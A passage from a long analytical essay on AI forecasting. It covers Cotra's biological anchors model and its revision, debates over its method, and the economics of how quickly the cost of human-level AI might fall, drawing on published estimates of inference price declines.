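In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He expected supercomputers to reach that level by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. Unlike Moravec, he made a separate forecast for the software. He expected neuroscientists to scan the brain in increasing detail and produce working models of its regions by the mid-2020s, and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he repeated the 2029 forecast and his forecast of a singularity in 2045.

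The year 2045 comes from a calculation about quantity:

- Ten billion human brains at 10^16 calculations per second make 10^26 in total.
- By 2045, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all of those brains together.
- If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it buys a billion times that amount.

He chose a billionfold increase as the change profound enough to call a singularity, but his argument doesn't depend on that exact number. A millionfold increase would have served about as well, and at the rate of progress he expected, it would have come seven or eight years earlier.

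### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, wrote the most detailed version of the hardware argument in 2020. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this more specifically as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. This differs from the definitions of AGI used elsewhere, since an AI could match people at most intellectual work before the economy grew nearly that fast.

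Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how much computation a human-level machine would need to run. Cotra asked how much it would take to train one, which for a neural network is vastly more. (Moravec had foreseen something like this. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, that would learn skills once and copy them into every robot.)

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. She took 10^15 FLOP per second as her central estimate for the brain and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Her formula for training was:

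training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model does per second of experience, about 10^16 FLOP. P is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, which she put at around 3 × 10^14. The term in brackets is the number of data points the model must learn from. K and α come from experiments on smaller models, and α is about 0.8. H is the "effective horizon", the average amount of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback.

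The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that handles customer service calls gets most of its feedback within seconds, because much of the job is producing sensible English. But if the model has to learn how to master new skills that each take people months, a single data point might last months.

Cotra's short-horizon case averaged about 32 seconds, and a reader of her work put its median data requirement at 22 trillion data points. At 10^16 FLOP per second, 32 seconds for each data point comes to about 7 × 10^30 FLOP. A one-year horizon multiplies this by about a million. Across the range of horizons, her median estimates ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

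She considered three other biological comparisons, or "anchors", and gave each possibility a weight.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation a brain does by age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes (750 million), with a long horizon | 10% |
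| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors predicts | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied a billion seconds (about 32 years) by 10^15 FLOP per second to get 10^24 FLOP, then raised this a thousandfold to 10^27. She did so partly because neural networks learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. She gave this anchor little weight because a large company could already have afforded 10^27 FLOP, or close to it, and nobody had produced transformative AI.

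For evolution, she treated the average ancestor as a tiny worm. About 10^21 nematodes at 10^4 FLOP per second use 10^25 FLOP every second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds of evolution. This total is more reasonable as a generous allowance than as an estimate of what AI will need, which would sound absurd. AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft, used less computation in all its training than evolution used in one second by her estimate. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

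Converting these requirements into dates took three more forecasts. Cotra assumed that:

- a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and would buy twice as much every 2.5 years;
- better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years;
- the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of a large country's GDP.

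By 2040, that means hardware improves 256-fold (eight doublings) and a training run costs about $180 billion, enough to buy 4.6 × 10^30 FLOP. If algorithms also improve 256-fold, the run is equivalent to about 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ignoring the ceilings she placed on some trends. That is well above the short-horizon estimate of 10^31 but far below the long-horizon estimate of 10^38. Averaged over all the anchors, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI computing trends, notes that the report is still a draft and runs to over 200 pages with appendices.

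### Cotra's revision in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She now gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she now set a lower threshold for what a model had to be able to do. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Now she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help automate everything else. If the field would otherwise need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up its work tenfold would reduce that to one year.

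The lower bar for transformative AI also made short horizons more likely. Cotra had seen little evidence that models could learn new skills as efficiently as people do, but she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need to. Programmers have left an enormous record of their work for models to learn from, and code gives quick feedback.

She also found that a dollar had bought almost ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had mistakenly assumed. The correction equals about eight years of falling hardware prices, but it makes the forecast date only two or three years earlier in a model where spending also grows and algorithms improve.

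Cotra counted one discovery as a reason for slightly *longer* timelines. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" result showed that the same amount of computation could produce a better model if the model had fewer parameters and was trained on more data. Cotra's method fixes the model's size by comparison with the brain, so a rule that calls for more data per parameter increases the computation needed for training. A commenter objected that learning to train models more efficiently should bring AI closer. The objection seems right, since developers don't have to build a brain-sized model if a smaller one will do.

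Other readers noticed that her probabilities rose by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and then by only 1 point a year. Cotra replied that AI was in a spending boom. Budgets could grow quickly because they had started small, but they couldn't keep growing at the same rate once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. She thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive during the boom, and that if it didn't, progress would slow.

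She acknowledged social pressures on her timelines. A big revision would make her earlier work look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to revise too little. In the other direction, most of her friends already expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard criticism that her timelines were too long and almost none that they were too short.

### How a gap of ten billion becomes a decade

By 2026 Cotra's median looked too late to most people who made such forecasts, mainly because the growth rates she had assumed were too low. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses John Crox's 2025 comparison of the report's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected "effective" training computation, which combines spending, hardware and algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold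 a year, and better algorithms made each unit of it about three times as useful every year.

Suppose, as an illustration, that human-level AI needs 10 orders of magnitude more effective computation than a lab has today. That is roughly the gap between GPT-3, at about 10^23 FLOP, and 10^33 FLOP, though nobody knows the true figure. If effective computation grows by a factor of g each year, the gap closes in 10 / log₁₀(g) years.

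| What grows | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance alone | 1.3-fold | 88 |
| Everything, as Cotra forecast | 3.6-fold | 18 |
| The same, with the measured rate for algorithms | 8.3-fold | 11 |
| Everything, as measured | 10.7-fold | 9.7 |

At 12-fold a year, which is within the likely error of such measurements, the gap would close in 9.3 years. Forecasters can therefore start from the same gap and predict that closing it will take most of a century or a single decade, depending on which trends they count.

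The third row shows that algorithms account for most of Cotra's error. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on transformative AI, since researchers can't directly optimize a system that nobody has built. She also warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Even the study's rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been too low. Alexander's explanation is that image classification was an easy task and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements to it, while many more remained at the frontier of AI.

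Fast growth also makes the forecast depend less on which biological anchor is used. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors start from amounts of brain computation that differ by 17 orders of magnitude. Closing that gap would take about 150 years with hardware progress alone, but less than 17 years with growth of 10.7-fold a year.

All of this assumes that the growth continues, but spending can't keep growing this fast for long. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year and physical computation grows 3.6-fold, bigger budgets and longer training runs have to supply the other 2.8-fold, which compounds to roughly 20,000-fold over 9.7 years. If bigger budgets supplied all of that, a training run that cost $5 million at the start would cost $100 billion at the end. A company might pay that once, but another decade at the same rate would raise the cost to $2,000 trillion, many times the annual output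 of the world economy. A forecast of about ten years therefore depends on the gap not being much bigger than expected, because any part left after the growth slows will take much longer to close.

### Does the brain's computation tell us anything about the date?

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was a mistake. In a dialogue published in 2021, he pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. Computers use both energy and computation very differently from brains. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but know almost nothing about the other two.

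He still expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought someone would probably find a much better method than scaling up the current one. He was confident that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses, since neurons are slow and noisy and evolution had little time to refine general intelligence. He also found it suspicious that 2052 was 32 years from 2020, close to Platt's thirty.

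Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the report doesn't make. Cotra had not claimed that AI would be developed the way her model described, or that her computation estimates alone determined the date. In another post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised but still found the method useful for setting limits on when AI might arrive.

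That is a good defense of the evolution anchor, because if blind selection produced human intelligence with 10^41 FLOP, researchers who can choose their goals and reuse what they learn will probably need less. It is a weaker defense of the median, the date of about 2050 that people quoted from the report. That date lies between two very distant limits, so it depends mostly on the weights, which Cotra said were partly matters of intuition.

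Alexander still thinks Cotra was right that progress would come from scale and would be smooth enough to measure. He also thinks the strange anchors hardly affected the result, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same answer. Tom Davidson built a successor to Cotra's model in 2023, and it gave a date of 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers. Alexander says that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, but that Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than Cotra's date, because the existing paradigm produced results faster.

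I would give Yudkowsky's criticism somewhat more credit.

The report's biggest error was about how quickly people would learn to use computation well, one of the two factors he said forecasters couldn't plot. That knowledge came through steady improvements rather than a single breakthrough, but it still moved the date by many years.

The 2030 result is also weaker support for the method than it looks. Alexander says it matches current opinion, but current opinion is a set of forecasts, including those of the AI Futures Project, his co-writers on *AI 2027*. He also compares Cotra's date with forecasts of AGI, although she was predicting an economy that doubles every two and a half years. Someone could expect AGI in 2030 and still think 2050 is a reasonable date for that rate of growth.

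### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, made a similar forecast without estimating the brain's computation. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AGI was about a decade away. By AGI he meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.

Karpathy listed what AI agents lacked to replace an employee or an intern. They weren't intelligent enough, didn't handle images and other media well enough, and were poor at operating a computer. They also couldn't learn continually, so they wouldn't remember later what a person had told them. Karpathy thought all of these problems were solvable but hard, and his ten-year estimate was a judgment based on about fifteen years in the field.

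He had learned from self-driving cars how long the last part of making a system reliable can take. A car that works 90% of the time is good enough for a demonstration, but a product might need 99.999%, and in his experience each additional nine takes about as much work as the one before. He had also found coding agents of little help in writing nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot, because its code was unlike the standard code they had learned from.

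Later evidence has overtaken him most clearly on coding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that by 2026 agents could often complete very large software engineering (SWE) tasks when the results were easy to check. Its author had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be a decent amount faster. He also thought that fairly simple improvements to the software around the models would make them much more useful.

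Karpathy's objection still partly holds, because agents succeed only "often" and on "easy-to-verify" tasks. An agent can keep trying until a program passes its tests, but most jobs have no such tests, and an employer needs more than frequent success. Agents have become better at operating equipment, including the laboratory instruments in Clark's examples, but this doesn't show that they can use any computer as reliably as an office worker.

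Continual learning is the hardest gap to call closed. An agent can finish a huge programming task without carrying anything it learned into the next one, so success at coding is weak evidence of continual learning. Lacking this ability is a serious shortcoming in a system that must do every economically valuable task, because people learn much of a job by doing it.

Cotra's revision suggests that the gap may matter less for the date than Karpathy thought. She also doubted that models would soon learn new skills as efficiently as people, but she expected them to speed up AI research before they could. Karpathy was skeptical of any sudden acceleration. He saw AI as a continuation of decades of automation in programming, from compilers to code completion, and expected economic growth to stay on its usual path. His ten-year estimate assumes that research continues at roughly its usual pace. If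 AI takes over enough of the research to speed it up severalfold, the same work could take only a few years.

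## Why would human-level AI become cheap soon after it exists?

The idea that AI could speed up its own development was, from early on, partly about making AI cheaper. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined researchers building a machine with the intelligence of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to "design a far more economical and larger machine". Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, gives Good's guess at the cost as $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good thought the machine would be "cheap at the price" because science would then advance explosively, but few employers would pay that much for one more worker.

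In the modern argument, people also make AI cheaper, so its price can fall even if the machine never redesigns itself. The first system with a new ability tends to be expensive, because a lab usually gets there first by outspending everyone else. Engineers then find cheaper ways to do the same thing.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes several ways AI becomes cheaper to run. New chips do more computation per dollar. Better algorithms let a smaller model match an older, larger one. In distillation, developers have a large model write out its reasoning on many problems and train a small model to imitate that reasoning. Developers also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between two versions of Claude Sonnet.

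These gains multiply. Suppose that over a year chips become 1.3 times cheaper per calculation, and a smaller model needs half the computation for each word and solves the same problem in half as many words. The cost of solving that problem falls by a factor of 1.3 × 2 × 2, or 5.2.

Competition turns lower costs into lower prices. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) compares the AI business to software, which is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each extra customer. Companies in such a business have a reason to set low prices to win customers early. But the same economics tend to leave only a few companies, so competition could weaken later.

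Epoch AI also gives reasons the fall in cost might slow. Models below some size may be too small for general, independent work, however well developers distill them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured savings may overstate the real ones.

### How long until AI costs no more than a worker?

If the cost falls by the same factor every year, the wait for cost parity is easy to calculate. After t years the cost is C₀ / f^t. Setting this equal to the wage w and taking logarithms gives

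t = ln(C₀/w) / ln(f).

- C₀ is what the first system costs for each hour of human-equivalent work, meaning work that would take a person an hour. It should include failed attempts. If an attempt costs $20 and half of them fail, each success costs $40.
- w is what an employer pays for an hour of human work. If competition from AI pushes wages down, AI has to become cheaper still to reach parity.
- f is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If f is 5, a $500 task costs $100 a year later.

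| First system's cost, relative to the wage | f = 1.3 | f = 3 | f = 5 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.8 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 17.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 times | 35.1 years | 8.4 years | 5.7 years | 4 years |

The first column shows roughly what falling hardware prices would achieve alone. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the overall price has recently fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Its example is an AI that can build a complicated web interface for $50,000. At a factor of 10, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. An error in C₀ matters less when prices fall quickly. If the first system costs ten times more than forecast, parity comes one year later at f = 10, but almost nine years later at f = 1.3.

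In an early calculation of this kind, Moravec (1978) estimated in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* that 10,000 supercomputers, at $10 million each, could match a human brain with the right program. He called the total of $100 billion "an offer easily refused". The cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years (an f of about 1.58), and at that rate the price would take 35 years to reach $10,000, about a year's pay at the time. Moravec expected the price to get there within twenty years, because he thought special-purpose circuits could be up to a thousand times as powerful as a general-purpose computer made from the same parts.

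Comparing the machine's purchase price with one year's salary somewhat overstates its relative cost, because the machine can work at night and last for several years. If the $100 billion machine ran continuously for five years, it would cost about $2.3 million an hour, compared with a wage of about $5. At Moravec's rate, its hourly cost would fall to that wage in 28 years instead of 35, ignoring electricity and repairs.

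The formula also leaves out human supervision, which doesn't get cheaper when chips do. If every hour of AI work needs twelve minutes of checking by someone paid $50 an hour, computing has to fall to $40 an hour instead of $50 for AI to match the cost of a human, which makes little difference. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, AI never matches that cost, however cheap computing becomes.

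### Training costs and running costs

The first human-level system might cost no more than a human worker. A developer pays to train a model once and can then use the same chips to run many copies of it. Forethought cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies.

Suppose a lab trains a human-level model on 100,000 chips for 100 days. At $2 per chip per hour, training costs $480 million. If each chip can then run ten copies at human speed, the lab has a million AI workers, and each costs 20 cents an hour to run. Spreading the training cost over a year of their work adds about 5 cents an hour. In the formula, C₀ is far below w, so t is negative, meaning cost parity came before human-level ability.

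Human-level AI would be more expensive to run if the model had to think for a long time to reach that level. Since 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them use more computation on each problem. This raises the cost of inference, which developers pay again for every task.

| Computation per hour of human-equivalent work | AI workers on the same chips | Running cost per hour | Training cost per hour, spread over one year |
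|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000,000 | $0.20 | $0.05 |
| 100 times as much | 10,000 | $20 | $5.50 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | $200 | $55 |

At a wage of $50, the last system is too expensive for ordinary work. Forethought argues that heavy use of inference could create an initial period when human-level AI exists but costs more than human workers. During that period, researchers could study the system and governments could see it demonstrated before it had much effect on the economy. The argument that human-level AI will *become* cheap therefore applies mostly to this case.

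### What happens if AI does the research?

If AI systems take over the work of making AI cheaper, the yearly factor f by which the cost falls could rise over time. Suppose the first system costs 10,000 times the human wage and the cost falls threefold in the first year. If f stays at 3, the cost matches the wage after 8.4 years. If the logarithm of f instead grows by half each year, f is 3, 5.2, 11.8 and 40.8 in the first four years. The cost then falls about 7,500-fold in those four years and matches the wage early in the fifth.

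In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether such an acceleration could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He models AI research as a large set of tasks and separates progress in capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do, from progress in efficiency, which is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

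Capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay everything else. A lab that improves only capability has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and it gets no additional AI workers.

Tadepalli tests the efficiency condition by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 on a natural logarithmic scale, so the ratio is 1.07. When the ratio is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the supply of AI labor. Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear physics has the same threshold.

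The capability estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate (here 50%). Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work still done by people. Excluding progress from more computing power, the capability ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold.

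Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different input values. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges were chosen only to span the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations.

This matters for the price of AI because efficiency in this model is almost the same as what better software contributes to f. If efficiency is the bottleneck, AI could take over most research tasks without the cost falling faster and faster. The decline could even slow, because labs achieved past gains while more than doubling their research staff each year, which they can't keep doing for long. The model also leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so even the 49% may be too high.

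AI could reach parity eventually without any of this. A steady f of 3 would get it there within a few years unless the first system were extremely expensive.

### Scarce chips and bigger models

The price of AI may not fall even if the cost of running it does. Suppose there are enough chips for one million AI workers, each costing $5 an hour to run, and employers want ten million at any price below $50 an hour. Employers will bid against each other until the price is close to $50, and whoever owns the chips will keep most of the difference between that price and the $5 running cost. A company that rents its chips may also face higher costs.

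AI has still reached cost parity in this example, but scarcity delays it from becoming much cheaper than people. The profit of $45 an hour gives companies a strong reason to build more chips and get more work out of each one. If efficiency alone improved fivefold a year, the same chips could run 25 million AI workers after two years, and the price would fall unless demand grew as fast.

Demand might well grow that fast. Employers would use AI labor at $20 an hour for work that wasn't worth $50 an hour, and labs would want the same chips for training and experiments. The shortage could be severe at first, since AI that matches top experts (the AI Futures Project's TED-AI) could arrive before there was enough hardware to replace most remote workers. The shortage therefore seems likely to matter for at least a few years, and longer if chip factories can't expand quickly.

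Developers might also use efficiency gains to build more capable systems instead of cheaper ones. Good's machine was to be both "more economical" and "larger", and a design can cost less per unit of thought but more in total. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), worries that measures of AI progress may be becoming like Formula 1, where engineers show what is possible at almost any price.

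Ord used a METR chart to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of human-equivalent software work. At the task length where each agent was most economical, the cost ranged from 40 cents to $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer. But at the limit of its ability, on tasks that would take a human about an hour and a half, OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour and failed half the time. If this pattern continued, each new ability would at first be too expensive to use, and forecasts based on ability alone would predict practical use too early.

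The $350 figure is probably too high. Ord notes that METR had only estimated the prices of some OpenAI models. The calculation also divides the budget for a task by the model's time horizon, but the model needs some of that budget to succeed on tasks much longer than its horizon. So its typical cost for a 90-minute task could be far lower.

The price of a fixed level of ability can fall even if the newest systems keep getting more expensive. Epoch AI makes this point in reply to Ord, who compared models that were all state of the art when they came out. Human-level ability is a fixed level, so once a lab reaches it, competitors can sell it for less, even if that lab goes on to build something more powerful and more expensive. Ord's objection is stronger when chips are scarce, because the more powerful systems will compete for the same hardware.

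### Ten steps to less than 1%

The strictest forecasts require AI to be both fully capable and cheap by the same date. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It distinguishes this from expensive superhuman AGI and from cheap AI with uneven abilities, either of which could arrive earlier. The paper splits the forecast into ten steps and estimates the chance of each by 2043, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

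| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
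| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The cost requirement has the lowest probability of any step. Without it, and with the other numbers unchanged, the result would be 2.5%. The result is also sensitive to moderate changes in several steps at once. Someone who gave the first five steps 90%, 80%, 60%, 80% and 80% would get about 10%.

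One critic called the paper's case "unnecessarily conjunctive" because better progress on one step can make up for a failure on another. For example, if algorithms turn out much more efficient than expected, AI becomes cheaper to run and the world needs fewer new chips. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring each number to be above its own average. This gives one in 32, when the true chance is one half.

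Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their probabilities were conditional. They agreed that the steps were "massively correlated" and said that their forecast for chip production would be far below 46% if they hadn't assumed success on the earlier steps. This answers the criticism that they treated the steps as independent, but not the criticism that some steps may be unnecessary. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the chance that all ten steps happen, which is lower than the chance of transformative AGI if only eight are needed.

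Conditional probabilities are also hard to estimate. If the first three steps succeeded against the forecasters' expectations, that would suggest their whole view of AI progress was too pessimistic, and they should become more optimistic about the remaining steps. People tend not to adjust enough for this.

Another commenter pointed out that the list includes five events that could derail progress but none that could rescue it. The commenter suggested adding an international race, a surge of investment, and an expensive superintelligence that makes the missing breakthroughs itself. Giving each a 5% chance raises the total probability from 0.4% to about 14%. One of the paper's writers agreed that including such events was reasonable and led to much higher numbers. The superintelligence scenario is essentially Good's argument, so the original calculation leaves out one of the main reasons to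 expect expensive AI to become cheap.

### Cheap AI may still spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a technology spreads only as fast as people and organizations change. They give the example of factories, which took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices organized around a central steam engine. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

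This argument is about wide use, so it could be right even if AI reached cost parity on schedule. A common reply is that human-level AI would require less reorganization than electricity did. An AI that can use email, read the company's documents and ask questions could join a team much as a new remote employee does, and could help with the reorganization too. AI labs have adopted their own systems quickly, but they probably find it easier to adopt AI than any other customer will.

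Lower prices should also speed up adoption after parity. Suppose an employer has to spend $100,000 reorganizing the work around each full-time job (2,000 hours a year) before an AI can do it. If the AI costs $45 an hour and a person costs $50, the employer saves $10,000 a year and needs ten years to recover the money. If the AI costs $5 an hour, the employer needs just over a year. A low price helps much less where the obstacle is a licensing rule or uncertainty about who is liable for mistakes. If many industries have obstacles like that, AI companies will earn less from their systems and have less to spend on chips and research, so the cost of AI will fall more slowly.

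## How fast has the cost of a fixed level of AI ability fallen?

By published estimates, the cost of a fixed level of AI ability falls by a factor of about 3 to 900 a year. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers chose to measure, and the estimates with the best data mostly lie between 3 and 10.

### The price of matching an old score

The largest figures come from Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). The study took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks, found the cheapest later models that matched each score, and fitted a trend to their prices per million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. It fell about 40-fold a year for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

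How far the price has fallen depends heavily on the test used to measure ability. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash matched its GPQA score for 13 cents, almost 300 times less. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 that month cost $2.19, only 17 times less. The GPQA score was probably easier to match, since GPT-4 had answered just 33% of the questions correctly and guessing among the four options gives 25%.

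The rate of 900-fold per year is for matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions. The price of doing so fell about 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to 12 cents, and the fitted trend extends that pace over a full year. No price in the study fell 900-fold within a year. The 12-cent model, Phi 4, is also the cheapest match for nine of the study's 21 milestones, so one small model that did unusually well on tests could have raised many of the rates.

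The measured rate of decline also depends on the start date. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), an economics paper on AI agents, repeats a popular figure from Stanford's AI Index, that the price of matching GPT-3.5's MMLU score fell from $20 to 7 cents between November 2022 and October 2024. That is an average fall of about 22-fold a year. But OpenAI released a $2 model at that level after three months, and from then on the average is about 8-fold a year. *Burning the Bridge* notes that the $20 and 7-cent figures are list prices for tokens, and that the price of having an agent do some work can differ. Both prices also appear in Epoch AI's data, so the AI Index figure adds little independent evidence.

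### The cost of getting an answer

Tokens are an awkward unit for comparing costs because models use very different numbers of them. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens, each answer costs five times as much.

The price per token can rise even as the cost of a fixed level of ability falls. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year.

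Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured what it costs to run a whole benchmark. They collected old token prices from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on the test. They then fitted this equation:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ · t

Here t is time in years. The β₁ term accounts for better scores costing more, and the cost of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. Their main results use only models that, when released, improved on the available combinations of score and price, since a buyer would have little reason to choose the others.

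| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5-fold to 10-fold fall each year. The software result is very uncertain because it rests on 13 data points. Its interval extends below 1, which means the cost could have risen. This uncertainty is a problem for forecasters because software engineering is the closest of the three tests to paid work.

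The last two columns separate the causes. Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On the mathematics test, that price fell 4.7-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves about 3.3 for better algorithms. The remaining 2.5-fold difference between 4.7 and 11.7 probably comes largely from falling profit margins on closed models. Margins can't keep shrinking once prices are near cost, so the open-weight rate may be a better guide to the long run.

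The split between chips and algorithms is uncertain because the factor of 1.4 measures only how much arithmetic a dollar buys, while running agents also depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If chips were already improving in these other ways in 2024 and 2025, some of the gain credited to algorithms came from hardware.

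Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are so far below Epoch AI's upper figures. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they leave out the period before April 2024, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and they have almost ten times as many models for each test. The estimated rate also depends on the statistical method. In an earlier analysis of token prices for open models, they found that prices fell about 12-fold a year when they followed only record-low prices within bands of similar scores, but 3-fold to 4-fold when they fitted one trend to all the models.

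Both research groups found that the price of high scores fell faster than the price of low ones. In Gundlach's data, the cost of the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. A new level of ability probably gets cheaper quickly at first, because the first model to reach it is inefficient, and then more slowly. The price of matching GPT-4's GPQA score fits this pattern. It fell to 13 cents in May 2024, then by only one more cent over the next seven months.

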